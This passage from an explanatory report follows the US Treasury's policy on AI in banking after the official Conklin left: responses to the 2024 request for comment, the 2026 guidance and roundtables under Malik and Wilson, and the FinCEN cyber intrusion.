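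The letters supported much of what he had said about suppliers. Generative AI needs so much data, computing power and money that small firms have to rely on a few large companies. Some respondents doubted that a small firm could make such a company meet the firm's standards, and wanted bank regulators to consider using their existing power to examine certain suppliers directly. This went further than anything in Conklin's published remarks, which relied on persuasion and cooperation.

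Several respondents liked simple disclosures modelled on nutrition labels. Others warned that demanding too much information about a model could help attackers or expose personal data and trade secrets. Some pointed out that a developer might refuse to hand over proprietary data that a bank needed to check the model. Another proposal was to certify products that met agreed standards, so that each bank would not have to judge the evidence itself. One respondent objected that a licensing requirement could reduce the number of companies in the market even further.

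Respondents suggested that Treasury collect and share data on suspicious transactions to improve fraud detection models. The March report had raised a similar idea.

Consumer groups also wrote in, and the summary covers the harm to customers that the March report had left out. According to one respondent, imprecise models for detecting suspicious activity had led banks to wrongly close more accounts, and customers had no process to appeal or to get frozen money back promptly. Jensen and Laxton give no figures for this. The claim is still relevant to the plan to spread large banks' methods to small ones, because small banks that used a shared model would also get its false alarms.

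The department made five recommendations, which U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* sets out. They called for:

- more cooperation at home and abroad on standards
- further study of gaps in regulation and of possible harm to consumers
- clearer expectations from supervisors
- more sharing of information about AI within the sector
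- legal checks by firms before they put AI into use

None of them committed Treasury to introducing labels or building a pool of fraud data. The administration changed the following month.

### When Conklin left

Conklin's departure date is not public. The undated biography on the ASU+GSV Summit page lists his Treasury titles and describes him as working under Adeyemo, so it probably describes the period before the administration changed in January 2025. It doesn't show whether he stayed on under the new administration.

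Paras Malik prepared the department's AI strategy as Chief AI Officer in September 2025, so Conklin had left that post by then. Cory Wilson held the cybersecurity post by February 2026. Conklin could have left the two jobs together or months apart, at any time after his remarks of July 2024.

Many of Conklin's colleagues left Treasury in 2025. That June, Bloomberg News' *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025) described the department's cybersecurity leadership as "decimated" by departures that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had pushed. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that the acting chief information officer, the chief technology officer and the chief information security officer were all leaving. There is no evidence of why Conklin left.

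One of those three was Brian Peretti, who had also been deputy Chief AI Officer and executive director of Treasury's AI board. According to his biography, Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience's *Brian J. Peretti*, he oversaw publication of the 2024 AI report and directed the work that followed across the department. After Peretti left as well, other officials became responsible for the ten next steps.

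No biography of Conklin mentions a job after Treasury, which leaves his present occupation unclear.

### Malik, Wilson and the push for adoption

Conklin was responsible for both AI and cybersecurity at Treasury. Malik now handles AI, and Wilson handles cybersecurity as deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.

Before joining Treasury, Malik was a managing director and partner at Boston Consulting Group, and earlier worked at Morgan Stanley, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the investment firm Bridgewater, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Paras Malik*. She is also counselor to the Treasury secretary.

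Her strategy, Malik (2025), *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, covers the department's own work. Treasury was testing a secure chatbot with staff in several departments and had opened a more secure environment for experiments with sensitive data. It also planned to buy AI coding tools and open a centre where employees could try new products. An AI Council with members from Treasury's bureaus would be accountable for the inventory of AI uses, which was the Chief AI Officer's duty in Conklin's time. The governance board would directly oversee high-impact uses and leave the rest to the bureaus.

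The work with banks continued under Wilson. In February 2026 Treasury began releasing six sets of guidance on AI. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* presented them as practical tools rather than rules. Wilson said they were meant to help "particularly small and mid-sized institutions". They covered governance, data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity, much of which had been on the March 2024 list of next steps.

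The guidance came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between the FSSCC and the regulators' committee FBIIC. In December 2024 Jensen and Laxton had written that Treasury was working with the same two bodies to set up an "AI Executive Steering Group" and address problems identified in the March report. The names differ slightly, but the later group looks like a continuation because its partners and task are so similar. This part of the programme seems to have outlasted the executive order and the officials who began it.

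Treasury's tone on adoption changed more. From March to May 2026, Treasury's AI Transformation Office and its staff for the Financial Stability Oversight Council held four roundtables on AI with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. The council, a body of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system, had listed the use of AI as a vulnerability in 2023. At the launch of the roundtables, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, called adoption "critical to America's financial stability", according to the U.S. Treasury announcement. She went further at the end, saying in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) that reluctance to innovate could itself become a risk to stability.

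Conklin had favoured adoption too. In April 2024 he promised to encourage "as much innovation in that space as reasonably possible", referring to the services that core providers sell to banks. But his published argument for adoption was mainly defensive, that small banks needed AI to keep up with criminals and larger competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described adoption as a contest between countries, in which those that deploy AI most effectively "will shape the next era of growth".

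The two arguments can lead to different policies. If the aim is to equalise defences, Treasury should give priority to the banks furthest behind, and a tool that only the largest banks can use may widen the gap. Rapid adoption by the largest banks would count as success if the aim is national growth. Treasury pursued both aims in 2026, with guidance directed especially at smaller institutions and a broader campaign for adoption across the industry.

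The third roundtable, on 27 April 2026, returned to several of Conklin's subjects. Firms asked regulators to help them share more information on problems such as check fraud. They also wanted more feedback on what the government learned from their reports of suspicious transactions, so they could improve their models. Some saw benefits in sandboxes where smaller firms could experiment with AI themselves. This went further than Benda's idea of passing on what large banks had learned in their own sandboxes. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) records these requests but doesn't attribute them to particular firms or measure how much sharing already took place.

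Participants also wanted federal standards and more legal protection for firms that share personal information to fight fraud. Conklin had said little in his remarks about legal obstacles to sharing. Without more protection, a bank that passes on a suspected fraudster's details could face a claim if the suspicion proves wrong or the data leaks, and a technical system for exchanging records doesn't remove that risk.

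Several firms complained that vendors may add AI to their products without telling the banks that use them. Labels like those Conklin supported can't help a bank that doesn't know a product uses AI, so vendors would first have to disclose it. Some respondents to the 2024 request had wanted vendors to disclose any use of AI.

Regulators have since moved toward more formal supervision. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator within Treasury, released a framework for supervising banks' use of AI, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

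Sharing data with the government also depends on how well the government protects it. On 24 November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that an intruder had gained access to a limited part of its systems (Trapnell, 2026, *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*). Investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the database that holds banks' reports of suspicious transactions (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). FinCEN disclosed the intrusion more than a year after Malik replaced Conklin as Chief AI Officer. It is not a measure of Conklin's work, but it gives banks a reason to ask about security before they contribute to a shared pool of fraud data.
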